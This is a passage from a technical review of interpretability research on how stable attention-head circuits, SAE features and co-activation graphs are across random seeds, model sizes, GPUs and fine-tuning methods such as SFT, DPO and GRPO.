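3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads make the repeated name less likely.

Tigges and colleagues followed this circuit through 300 billion tokens of pretraining, in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In the smallest model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. On a different task, choosing a plausible end year for a war, the main head for continuing sequences weakened late in training just as a head in layer 11 took on the same behaviour, and the model's performance remained stable.

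To find out whether the algorithm had changed, the team divided the effect of ablating the heads named in each step of the circuit by the effect of ablating everything that could have influenced that step. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, with no dramatic shifts during training. "The same algorithm" here means that these ratios stayed high. At a ratio of 50%, components that the description omits account for half of the effect.

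In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) found a similar turnover of induction heads in three models with about a billion active parameters, one each from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE families. About two-thirds of each final circuit was in place within the first 2% of training. But many early heads later dropped out and others joined, so only about a third of the heads in either the early or the final circuit were in both. Some heads that seemed to drop out had become duplicate-token heads, and ablation showed that the circuit still depended on them.

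The heads can probably change while the algorithm stays the same because training rewards correct predictions, regardless of which heads produce them. Every head adds its output to the residual stream, and later components take the total as input. A name-mover head can therefore use the information that "John" is a repeat whichever earlier head supplied it, as long as the information is in a usable form. The main constraint is that a head must be in an earlier layer than the heads that use its output. Many arrangements meet this condition, and the random seed may determine which one a model learns. Tigges and colleagues also suspect that other heads compensate when one weakens, but they did not test this.

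However, their study had only one run at each size. It shows that the algorithm survives further training and changes of scale, but it doesn't test whether the algorithm would also survive a new pretraining seed. They also warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms, as happened with McCoy's BERT models.

### What changes with size

Tigges and colleagues found similar but not identical circuits across model sizes. Unlike the larger models, the 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate-token heads. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task, and the set of components in each circuit changed less during training.

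Agreement between whole models also depends on size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of five Pythia seeds at each size. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) · log[p(s)/q(s)],

which is zero when two models give every token s the same probability. The seeds became more alike up to about step 256, while they were learning how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, and slowly converged again afterwards. Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare words, the seeds finished further apart than they began.

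The previous-token heads in Trott's study appear during the period of sharp divergence. Models can evidently develop the same kind of head at the same time while their predictions diverge, so a shared component is weak evidence of shared behaviour. Fehlauer and colleagues measured only outputs, so their results do not show whether the internal components of larger models also become more alike.

Van der Wal and colleagues found similarly mixed results. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read information such as parts of speech and topic from the models' activations. The probes' performance changed over pretraining in almost the same way at every model size, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. But models trained with different seeds agreed only moderately on multiple-choice questions, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

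Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers. Seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model had sudden spikes in loss and drops in accuracy, and their weight statistics became abnormal long before their scores fell. A study that picked one of the ten runs of that size at random would have a one-in-five chance of getting an unstable one. Yang and Park fine-tuned the same ten runs, so the two outliers may account for some of the spread in their results. One of the outliers was also among Fehlauer's five seeds, which probably made the largest models look less alike than they otherwise would.

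Position is even less dependable across model families. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) ablated attention heads in three sizes each of Pythia and Qwen2.5 to find the head that mattered most in each model on the John-and-Mary task. In all three Pythia models, this head was between halfway and two-thirds of the way through the network. In Qwen2.5, it was in the last layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter model and in the first layer of the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models.

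Venkatesh attributes the differences between the families to Qwen2.5's attention mechanism, in which groups of heads share some of their weights. But the families also differ in training data, and with one model per size, the effect of the seed can't be separated out. The first layer was also the bottleneck for recalling facts in the two larger Qwen models, so ablating it may have broken something both tasks need without locating the circuit for either.

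Studies sometimes disagree on whether a component exists at all. Venkatesh found no measurable induction circuit in the 160-million-parameter Pythia, which did worse than chance at continuing repeated sequences of random tokens. Tigges and colleagues found induction heads contributing to the John-and-Mary circuit in a model of the same name and size. The two tests used different tasks, which may explain the disagreement.

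### What a fine-tuning study can safely name

The five axes of correspondence help to sort claims by how far they are likely to carry.

| Axis | A claim that a fine-tuning study might make | Support from base models |
|---|---|---|
| Function | "Fine-tuning strengthens previous-token heads" | Good for simple attention patterns; causal role across seeds mostly untested |
| Position | "Fine-tuning changes the head in layer 4" | Poor even between seeds; relative depth is a rough guide within Pythia and fails in Qwen2.5 |
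| Development | "The change appears after 200 steps of fine-tuning" | None directly, since the agreement on timing concerns pretraining |
| Relations | "Name-mover heads come to rely more on S-inhibition heads" | Good across Pythia sizes, with one run per size |
| Configuration | "Fine-tuning moves activations along this direction" | Little, since CKA ignores rotation |

Researchers need an attention head's layer and head number to check a result on the same model. To look for its counterpart in other models, they also need a description of what the head does and the test used to identify it.

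### The lack of tests on very large models

Circuit studies mostly use models of around 8 billion parameters or fewer, according to *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026). Many use far smaller ones, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives GPT-2 Small and the 70-million-parameter Pythia as typical examples. Lieberum and colleagues (2023) are a rare exception, having studied the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. According to Venkatesh's summary of that study, the standard techniques still worked, but the researchers only partly understood the components they found.

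There may be no published test of whether the same components recur in models above 70 billion parameters, though this is hard to confirm because developers often do not disclose the size of their largest models. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) suggests that such work is difficult because larger models have many more possible combinations of heads across layers, may pack more features into overlapping directions, and may spread the causes of each output over more components.

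None of the studies described here compares individual heads across pretraining seeds in a model with more than 410 million parameters, about 170 times fewer than Chinchilla has. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models pretrained with different seeds, but its creators had not released the checkpoints.

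## Separating a fine-tuning effect from differences between reruns

To separate a fine-tuning recipe's effect from the seed's, a researcher can run the recipe with several seeds and check whether the resulting models differ more from the base model than from one another. Chen and colleagues did this for SFT, DPO and GRPO, mainly on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. They also rechecked their own earlier results and withdrew several.

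All the runs trained the model to call functions, which means turning a request into a correctly written command for another program. SFT used 900 example calls and 29 training steps. DPO used 398 pairs of one correct and one incorrect call, and the researchers examined models after 12, 29 and 60 steps. GRPO rewarded correct calls for 100 to 300 steps.

### Turning two models into a distance

The comparison relies on two SAEs trained on the base model, one for layer 14 and one for layer 22. Each has 32,768 features and makes exactly 50 of them active at a time. Chen's team ran every model on the same 500 passages of general text and recorded the active features at the last token. For feature i in layer 14 and feature j in layer 22, the strength of the connection is

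w(i, j) = (1/500) · Σₓ zᵢ(x) · zⱼ(x),

where zᵢ(x) is the activity of feature i on passage x. The sum includes only the 2,000 largest products from each passage. The weight is large if the two features are often strongly active on the same passages. The 10,000 pairs with the largest weights are the edges of the model's co-activation graph. An edge means only that two features tend to be active together, which can happen without either affecting the other.

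Because every model goes through the same two SAEs, an edge in one graph has an exact counterpart in the others. The edge Jaccard similarity J is the number of edges that two graphs share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J = |E ∩ E′| / |E ∪ E′|, and the distance is D = 1 − J.

Suppose each graph kept only five edges. The base has edges 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the fine-tuned model has 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. They share four of the six distinct edges, so J is 0.67 and D is 0.33. In the real graphs, a distance of 0.06 means about 310 of the 10,000 edges in each graph are absent from the other.

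The rerun band runs from the smallest distance between any two reruns to the largest. Four reruns form six pairs, which give six distances. A fine-tuned model lies outside the band if it is further from the base than any two reruns are from each other.

The band includes variation that the seed doesn't cause. When the researchers trained a DPO model twice on the same machine with the same seed and data, the two runs matched for five steps and then diverged, presumably because of small numerical differences in the GPU's calculations.

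### How far each method moved the model

The four SFT reruns were 0.034 to 0.038 from each other and 0.057 to 0.061 from the base. These distances mean that SFT replaced roughly 290 to 320 edges, while any two SFT models differed in about 175 to 195. All four reruns lay outside the band, as did the SFT model from the original analysis.

| Base model and method | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Models outside the band |
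|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama, SFT | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen, DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen, DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen, DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen, GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

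The original SFT model was 17.8 standard deviations further from the base than the reruns were, on average, from one another. This figure is not a measure of probability, because the six distances between reruns come from only four models. With four reruns, this comparison cannot support a p-value below 1/5, however large the gap.

The better evidence is that the result held when the researchers repeated the experiment. In the Llama-3.1-8B experiment, which they planned in advance and ran with a different family of SAEs, the smallest distance between an SFT model and its base was 1.7 times the largest distance between two reruns. They later trained 20 SFT reruns on Qwen. The 190 pairwise distances between these reruns ranged from 0.030 to 0.039, and all 20 were at least 0.057 from the base.

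The result also holds without LoRA. When Chen's team trained all the weights on the same data, SFT replaced 18% to 19% of the edges, while reruns differed by 5% to 7%.

The DPO results are harder to interpret. The DPO models' distance from the base model barely changed between 12 and 60 steps and was always close to the largest distance between reruns. As training lengthened, the number of DPO models outside the band went from three to one and back to three. At 29 steps, between zero and three of the four DPO models fell outside the band on four other measures, depending on the measure. Every SFT rerun was outside it on all five measures.

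SFT and DPO can be compared directly, without a band. After 29 steps, the four SFT models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base and the four DPO models were 0.032 to 0.036 from it. The gap between the groups was about five times the spread within either. If the method made no difference, the two groups would completely separate only about once in 35 times.

The initial DPO runs all used the same data order, which could have made them look too similar. Four new runs with shuffled data also stayed well below the SFT range.

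However, the two recipes differed in more than their training objective. DPO used a learning rate ten times lower, which by itself would tend to keep a model closer to its base. It also used fewer than half as many training examples. The experiment therefore does not show that DPO changes a model less than SFT does under otherwise equal conditions.

### What GRPO's result leaves open

None of the five GRPO models lay outside the band, although GRPO had clearly taught the original model its task. The model's accuracy on 100 held-out function calls rose from 53% to about 89%. SFT reached 64%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance on so few items. These results don't show that reinforcement learning improved the behaviour while leaving the internals alone. Chen and colleagues drew a similar contrast in an early draft of the paper but withdrew it.

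A distance within the band doesn't rule out a change shared by every run. In the invented example, suppose a second rerun has edges 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. Both fine-tuned models have lost edge 5, but each has gained a different edge, so they are 0.33 apart, the same distance as each is from the base. Comparing distances alone would miss the shared loss of edge 5.

The GRPO band was also wider than a pure rerun band would be, because the models had trained for different numbers of steps and one had a modified reward. A wider band makes a real effect easier to miss. The researchers also measured the graphs on general text, whereas GRPO may have changed mainly how the model handles function calls. When they repeated the analysis on function-calling prompts, the distances between GRPO runs varied about 25 times as much and even SFT no longer stood out, so that test could not have detected an effect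 of the size they were looking for.

A result inside the band therefore means only that no effect was detected. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the usual procedure: researchers decide how large an effect would have to be to matter, then test whether the data rule out effects that large in either direction.

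The distinction can change the conclusions drawn from a set of studies. In *Replication of null results* (2024), Pawel, Heyard and colleagues re-examined 15 findings of no effect from a project that repeated cancer biology experiments. The project had counted 11 as successfully replicated because neither the original study nor the repeat found a significant effect. Only four passed an equivalence test, even with a generous limit on how large an effect could be and still count as negligible.

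Chen's team set no such limit. They probably had no basis for choosing one, since nobody knows how many edges must change to affect what a model does.

### Errors that the controls caught

As a first control, the team measured the base model in the same way as the models fine-tuned from it. The top 1% of active layer-22 features received 42.7% of the total edge weight in the base model's graph and 42.9% in the original GRPO model's. Shuffling the weights among the edges of the base graph lowers the share to about 33%, so the concentration is far from random. Without the base model's figure, someone might have attributed this concentration to reinforcement learning.

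Like Qwen, Gemma-2-2B shows high concentration before any reinforcement learning. The corresponding share was 34.7% in the base model and about six points higher in Google's instruction-tuned version, which had gone through much heavier training. Some of that rise may come from testing a chat model on text without its usual chat formatting.

Another error came from the size of the SAE dictionaries. An earlier draft of the paper reported that concentration rose from 51.1% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 84.0% in an 8-billion-parameter one, which looked like a scaling law. The 51.1% actually came from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. It was also the share of the top 1% of active features, while the 84.0% was the share of the top 1% of the whole dictionary.

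With the whole dictionary used for both Qwen models, the top 1% of features still held a larger share of the weight in the larger model, 84.0% compared with 71.1%. But the larger model's dictionary was twice as wide, so its top 1% contained 655 features instead of 328, and a larger group will receive more of the weight. Among active features only, the share fell from 42.7% to 35.2%. Other SAE-like dictionaries for Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters also showed no steady increase with model size.

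Some measures could not have shown an effect. One is the average number of active features, which these SAEs fix at 50 for every model. Researchers often take a fall in this number as a sign that training has made a model's representations sparser.

The team also withdrew an apparent effect of 30.7 standard deviations on another similarity measure. They had stored the similarities to four decimal places, but the reruns differed by less than 0.0001, so the standard deviation they divided by reflected only rounding error.

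The first version of the DPO data also had a problem. Its rejected answers were all passages of reasoning, with no function calls, so a model trained on them would have learned to prefer one format over the other, regardless of whether the calls were accurate. The researchers noticed this before training and rebuilt the dataset, which is why it has only 398 pairs.

### The GPU effect and the size of the noise

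The team withdrew the DPO finding because it came from mixing GPU types. In the original analysis, the number of models outside the band rose from zero of four after 12 steps to two after 29 and all four after 60. But the team had built the base model's graph on an L40S and the DPO graphs on A100s and H100s. After they rebuilt everything on an H200, the counts became three, one and three. The SFT results barely changed.

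GPUs round after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total, and different types of GPU use different orders. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Cooper, Jeong and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications with standard software on three types of GPU, and none gave identical results on all three.

The differences were tiny, but in a co-activation graph even a tiny change in weight can push an edge over the 10,000-edge cutoff. Many edges are probably close to the cutoff, since half the edges in the base graph have weights below 17.2, while the strongest has a weight of 3,597.

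The SAEs also have a cutoff, because only the 50 highest-scoring features can be active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested such SAEs in three small Pythia models. Removing one active feature changed which features were active in the next layer's SAE in 74% to 89% of cases, and weakening it by a tenth did so in 19% to 25%. Both interventions are far larger than a rounding error, but the results show how easily one feature near the cutoff can replace another.

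Rebuilding an unchanged model's graph on a different GPU moved the graph by 0.030 to 0.037. DPO and GRPO moved the model about as far from its base, and the Qwen LoRA reruns were about as far apart. Almost any small disturbance may therefore produce a distance of around 0.03 in this measure. If so, much of the distance between SFT reruns could come from edges changing places near the cutoff, and the models may have learned more similar things than the distances suggest. It would also explain why DPO's distance hardly grew when training lasted five times as long.

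The SFT effect is larger than this noise and also appears on measures that use neither an edge cutoff nor an SAE. When Chen's team replaced the trained SAEs with random directions, keeping the same number active, SFT still stood out clearly from the distances between GRPO runs. They tried only one random set, but this is good evidence that the change can be detected without meaningful SAE features, though they are needed to explain what changed.

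### Changed edges and unchanged influence

To see what SFT had changed, the researchers looked for edges that the base model and all six original GRPO models kept but the original SFT model lost. They found 138, of which 86 led to the same layer-22 feature. This feature responds to numbers, blank space and markup, and is active on 62% of tokens. The layer-14 features that lost the most weight respond to boilerplate and common function words, so SFT might have made the model attend less to boilerplate.

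Ablating the layer-14 features raised the layer-22 feature's activity by 4.9% in the base model and 5.7% in the SFT model. The layer-14 features therefore slightly suppressed it in both models, and no less after SFT, so a weaker influence does not explain the lost edges.

This probe covered only a handful of features. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives a more general reason for doubting that new edges mean a new mechanism. In five Pythia models, repeated searches for the circuit behind a simple copying task found different sets of edges that did the same job. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

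Chen's team therefore ran a larger causal test, fixing the analysis and possible verdicts in advance. They selected one group of layer-14 features that had only gained edges under SFT and another that had only lost them. They then replaced each group's contribution to the activations with its contribution on an unrelated prompt and measured the change in next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They did this in both models on 4,816 new prompts.

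Each group first had to pass a check by mattering more, in its own model, than random features that were active equally often. For the gaining features this meant the SFT model, and for the losing features the base. The main result was the interaction

I = [Δ(SFT, gaining) − Δ(SFT, losing)] − [Δ(base, gaining) − Δ(base, losing)],

where Δ is the average change in a model's output after the researchers disturb one group of features. If SFT had built a mechanism from the gaining features, they should matter more in the SFT model than in the base, and I should be positive. Subtracting the base model's results removes the effect of features that are simply important everywhere.

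The team repeated the test on graphs with 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 edges, in case the result depended on where they set the cutoff.

| Edges kept | Gaining features in SFT model, relative to random | Losing features in base model, relative to random | Interaction I (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37× | 0.3× | Failed the check |
| 5,000 | 22× | 2.0× | −0.027 (−0.033 to −0.022) |
| 10,000 | 12× | 7.9× | −0.016 (−0.022 to −0.011) |

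The gaining features clearly mattered, although less than the averages suggest. At 10,000 edges, their median effect was 3.5 times that of random features. But they mattered in the base model too. At 5,000 edges, disturbing them changed the base model's output by 0.58 and the SFT model's by 0.55. Where the test passed the check, the interaction was negative, meaning that the gaining features became slightly less important relative to the losing features after SFT. In a second SFT run, the test failed the check at the two smaller sizes, and the interaction at 10,000 edges was again negative.

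The overall verdict was "mixed" under the rules set in advance, and Chen and colleagues stopped describing the effect of SFT as "rewiring". The test covered features in only one layer, so there could still be a new mechanism elsewhere in the network. But a repeatable change in which features are active together is evidently not enough to establish that a new mechanism exists.

### Beyond one small model and one dataset

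The full comparison of SFT, DPO and GRPO covers only Qwen3-1.7B, and the Llama experiment repeated only the SFT part. Every rerun started from one of these two base models, so the bands don't include variation from the pretraining seed.

The training data were also narrow. The financial-advice model and others like it lost most of their readable traces when researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their SFT effect may be a trace of the same kind, but they did not test a mixed dataset.

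They also tested a more realistic case, Tulu 3, a public series of models that starts from Llama-3.1-8B and goes through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. SFT moved the graph by 0.30, about seven times as far as the small LoRA runs did from the same base with the same SAEs. DPO moved it by a further 0.20. This DPO stage trained all the weights on 271,000 preference pairs, so the faint effect of 398 pairs on Qwen is a poor guide to what DPO does at full scale.

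Two reinforcement-learning runs then moved the graph by 0.04 and 0.09 from the DPO model. The resulting models were 0.10 apart, so each was closer to the DPO model than to the other. But the two runs used different algorithms and settings, so the distance between them does not measure how much reruns of the same training would differ. The public series has only one SFT model and one DPO model, so it cannot be used to estimate rerun differences for those stages either.

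Reinforcement learning does appear to leave a distinct pattern in the Tulu models on another measure, RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions a model's activations effectively occupy. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that RankMe rose steadily during SFT and fell steadily during reinforcement learning. That pattern comes from a single series of models, so it too would need reruns before anyone could attribute it to the training method.

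## Variation introduced by the analysis tools

If Chen and colleagues had retrained their two SAEs from a new seed, the new dictionaries would probably have contained partly different features, and their account of what SFT changed might have included different ones. Researchers measure this variation by holding the model fixed and rerunning only the tool.

### Matching the features of two SAEs

Like attention heads, SAE features have no fixed order, so researchers cannot match them across SAEs by number. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. This similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder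 vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared about 30% of them. Two SAEs with 32,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

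Many unmatched features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model's description of it predicted its activations well. The most similar feature in the second SAE responded to something unrelated. A researcher using an SAE to list what fine-tuning added to a model could therefore miss an interpretable feature because the SAE happened not to learn it.

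Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was also lower across seeds for TopK SAEs than for older ReLU SAEs with the same number of active features. ReLU SAEs limit active features through a penalty on total activity during training, while TopK SAEs keep the k most active features and set the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind had started every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection from the same seed, so agreement between those SAEs may partly reflect shared starting weights.

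### Different features in the same subspace

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature i in one SAE, they estimated how often it reappears:

p(i) = (number of other SAEs with a decoder vector at similarity 0.7 or more) / 95.

The average was about 0.75. Roughly 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used different models and required the encoder vectors to match too.

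Unstable features rarely recurred individually, but as a group they covered much the same part of activation space in every run. The directions that best summarised one SAE's unstable features summarised another's almost as well.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose that some of a layer's activations lie in a plane, spread evenly around the origin. One SAE might learn three features in this plane, pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°. An SAE can only add features in positive amounts, but every point in the plane lies between two of these directions, so two active features are enough to reconstruct it exactly. Another SAE might learn features at 60°, 180° and 300°, which work just as well. To reconstruct a point one unit from the origin at 0°, the first SAE needs one feature and the second needs two, those at 60° and 300°, each with an activity of 1. For a point at 60°, the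 first needs two and the second needs one. Neither SAE has an advantage over the whole plane, so the seed determines which set is learned. The nearest features of the two SAEs are 60° apart, with a similarity of 0.5, so none of them match under the 0.7 rule, although both sets describe the same plane.

If the points clustered along three directions instead, features aligned with those directions could represent them with less activity, so most seeds should find those features. Gerasimov's team saw both outcomes in synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. The 80 features that pointed in unrelated directions appeared in nearly every SAE. The other 20 lay in one plane, and the SAE features that represented them reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

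In real GPT-2 activations, the unstable features spread over the equivalent of about 60% of the model's dimensions, so recovering their subspace is much less informative than recovering a plane would be. Gerasimov and colleagues also do not claim that all unstable features arise this way.

With longer training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE mattered more than training length.

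| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The most stable SAE in the table also reconstructs the activations least well, so choosing an SAE for stability has a cost.

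### Predicting stability from one run

Few researchers can train 96 SAEs to check a feature. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict stability from a single training run. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m at each of three values of k, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs with the same k. About 64% of features were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256. The layer has 512 dimensions, so 256 active features are probably not sparse enough to single out particular directions. At k = 256, nearly 80% of features were almost never active, and only about 16% of the rest were stable.

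At k = 64, a classifier using six simple statistics ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. The test excluded features that matched in only one of the other two SAEs, and these features are presumably the hardest to classify.

The best single predictor of whether a feature recurred was how close its decoder vector was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions recurred more often. Lim's team had expected the opposite, because they thought crowded regions would leave more freedom for different solutions. Most crowded features were not simply matched to the wrong neighbour, since matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. It is still unclear why crowded features are more stable.

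The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 its success rate was 41%, worse than chance, but rose to 77% after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own range. The classifier could flag doubtful features with little compute, but the researchers tested it only on base models.

### Circuits as estimates

To find a circuit, researchers usually pair each prompt x with a corrupted version x′ that calls for a different answer. They then score each edge e, a connection between two components, by replacing its activation:

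S(e) = Y(x, with e set to its value on x′) − Y(x),

where Y measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer. They average the scores over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest effects. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that this makes a circuit an estimate from a sample, which should come with a measure of uncertainty.

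In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was often about half its mean. Exact scores are slow to compute, so most studies use a faster gradient-based approximation called edge attribution patching. With this approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Keeping only the top edges then turns small differences in score into different circuits, much as the 10,000-edge cutoff did in Chen's graphs.

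Méloux and colleagues repeated the search with EAP-IG, a more accurate version that averages gradients over several steps between the corrupted and clean prompts. They tested GPT-2 small and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks. The average Jaccard overlap between circuits was about 0.8 with new examples or paraphrased prompts, but 0.56 when they resampled the original examples with replacement. Oddly, resampling changed the circuits more than new examples did, perhaps partly because each resample leaves out about 37% of the distinct examples.

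The Llama circuits varied more than the GPT-2 ones, and instruction tuning had little effect on this. If a study finds a circuit overlap of 0.56 between a base model and its fine-tuned version, resampling the prompts for a single model might have produced just as large a difference.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. Méloux's team found circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama with seven combinations of settings and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. On the John-and-Mary task, the lowest overlap was 0.07. But these circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, so a single edge changes the overlap considerably, and each of the seven gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The circuits may differ because none of them captures how the model does the task.

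Some of this variation comes from the scoring method. EAP-IG weights every step between the corrupted and clean prompts equally. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces CEAP, which weights each step by how much the edge's activation changes during that step. Circuits found with CEAP on separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with each other at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more.

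A better estimator doesn't remove the effect of rephrasing. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts testing subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups by template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups, which suggests that the model handles the two kinds of wording differently. Méloux found a milder effect from paraphrasing, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Wu's result, because Méloux compared circuits averaged over many prompts. A claim that fine-tuning changed "the circuit" for a task should therefore state which wordings it covers.

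Wu's team considers a third kind of variation largely benign. A circuit that works well on average can get terrible scores on individual prompts, because the usual measure of its error is

U = |1 − Q(circuit) / Q(model)|,

where Q is how much the preference for the correct answer changes between the corrupted and the clean prompt. If Q is 0.01 for the model and 0.21 for the circuit, U is 20, although the two differ by only 0.2. The extreme scores came mostly from prompts where the full model barely reacted to the change. This is a good reason not to read much into one prompt's score, though a few such prompts can still dominate an average.

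Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against small changes in the data. Their method runs any circuit search on many random subsets of the examples and keeps an edge only if it appears in nearly all the resulting circuits. If each subset leaves out every example with probability p and the method requires a share τ of the votes, its decisions on the edges it certifies would, with high confidence, survive any

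r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

additions, removals or replacements of examples. With p and τ both at 0.9, r is 4. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. But a guarantee against four edits says nothing about a new template or a different scoring method.

### Features that only look new after chat training

Crosscoders might seem to avoid the matching problem, because they learn a single dictionary for the base model and the chat model together. Each feature has one activity, f, and two decoder vectors, d(base) and d(chat). If the base vector shrinks to zero, researchers have taken the feature to be "chat-only", a concept that chat training introduced. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the training penalty can produce such features by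 itself. For each feature, the standard crosscoder adds

f · (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖)

to the loss. If a concept is present but weaker in the base model, a short base vector improves the reconstruction only a little. Once the penalty outweighs that benefit, training sets the vector to zero and the concept ends up in the base model's reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

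A second fault, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is a sum. The penalty on one shared feature is f · ‖d(base)‖ + f · ‖d(chat)‖. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature with the same activity incur the same total penalty, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. Minder's team found pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To detect both faults, they found the multiple of each chat-only feature's chat vector that best fitted the base model's activations, then divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed this check.

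Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which sets the average number of active features across a batch of text, solved this. The change removes the pressure that pushed the base vector towards zero, and splitting one concept in two now uses two of the limited number of active features. Most of the chat-only features in the new crosscoder passed the test.

Minder and colleagues also tested the features causally. They added chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how much closer the predictions moved to the chat model's. They ranked the new crosscoder's 3,176 most chat-specific features by the relative length of their two vectors. Over the first few tokens of a response, adding the top half reduced the divergence from the chat model's predictions by 50%, while adding the bottom half reduced it by 6%. In the standard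 crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the features that most affected the predictions.

The corrected crosscoder still cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new situations. Its list of chat-only features might also change with the seed, since BatchTopK SAEs were as dependent on the seed as TopK ones in Gerasimov's study.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

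In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon while scanning its brain. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a BERT with random weights. Some of its activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive or negative, and a probe had some success at telling the two apart.

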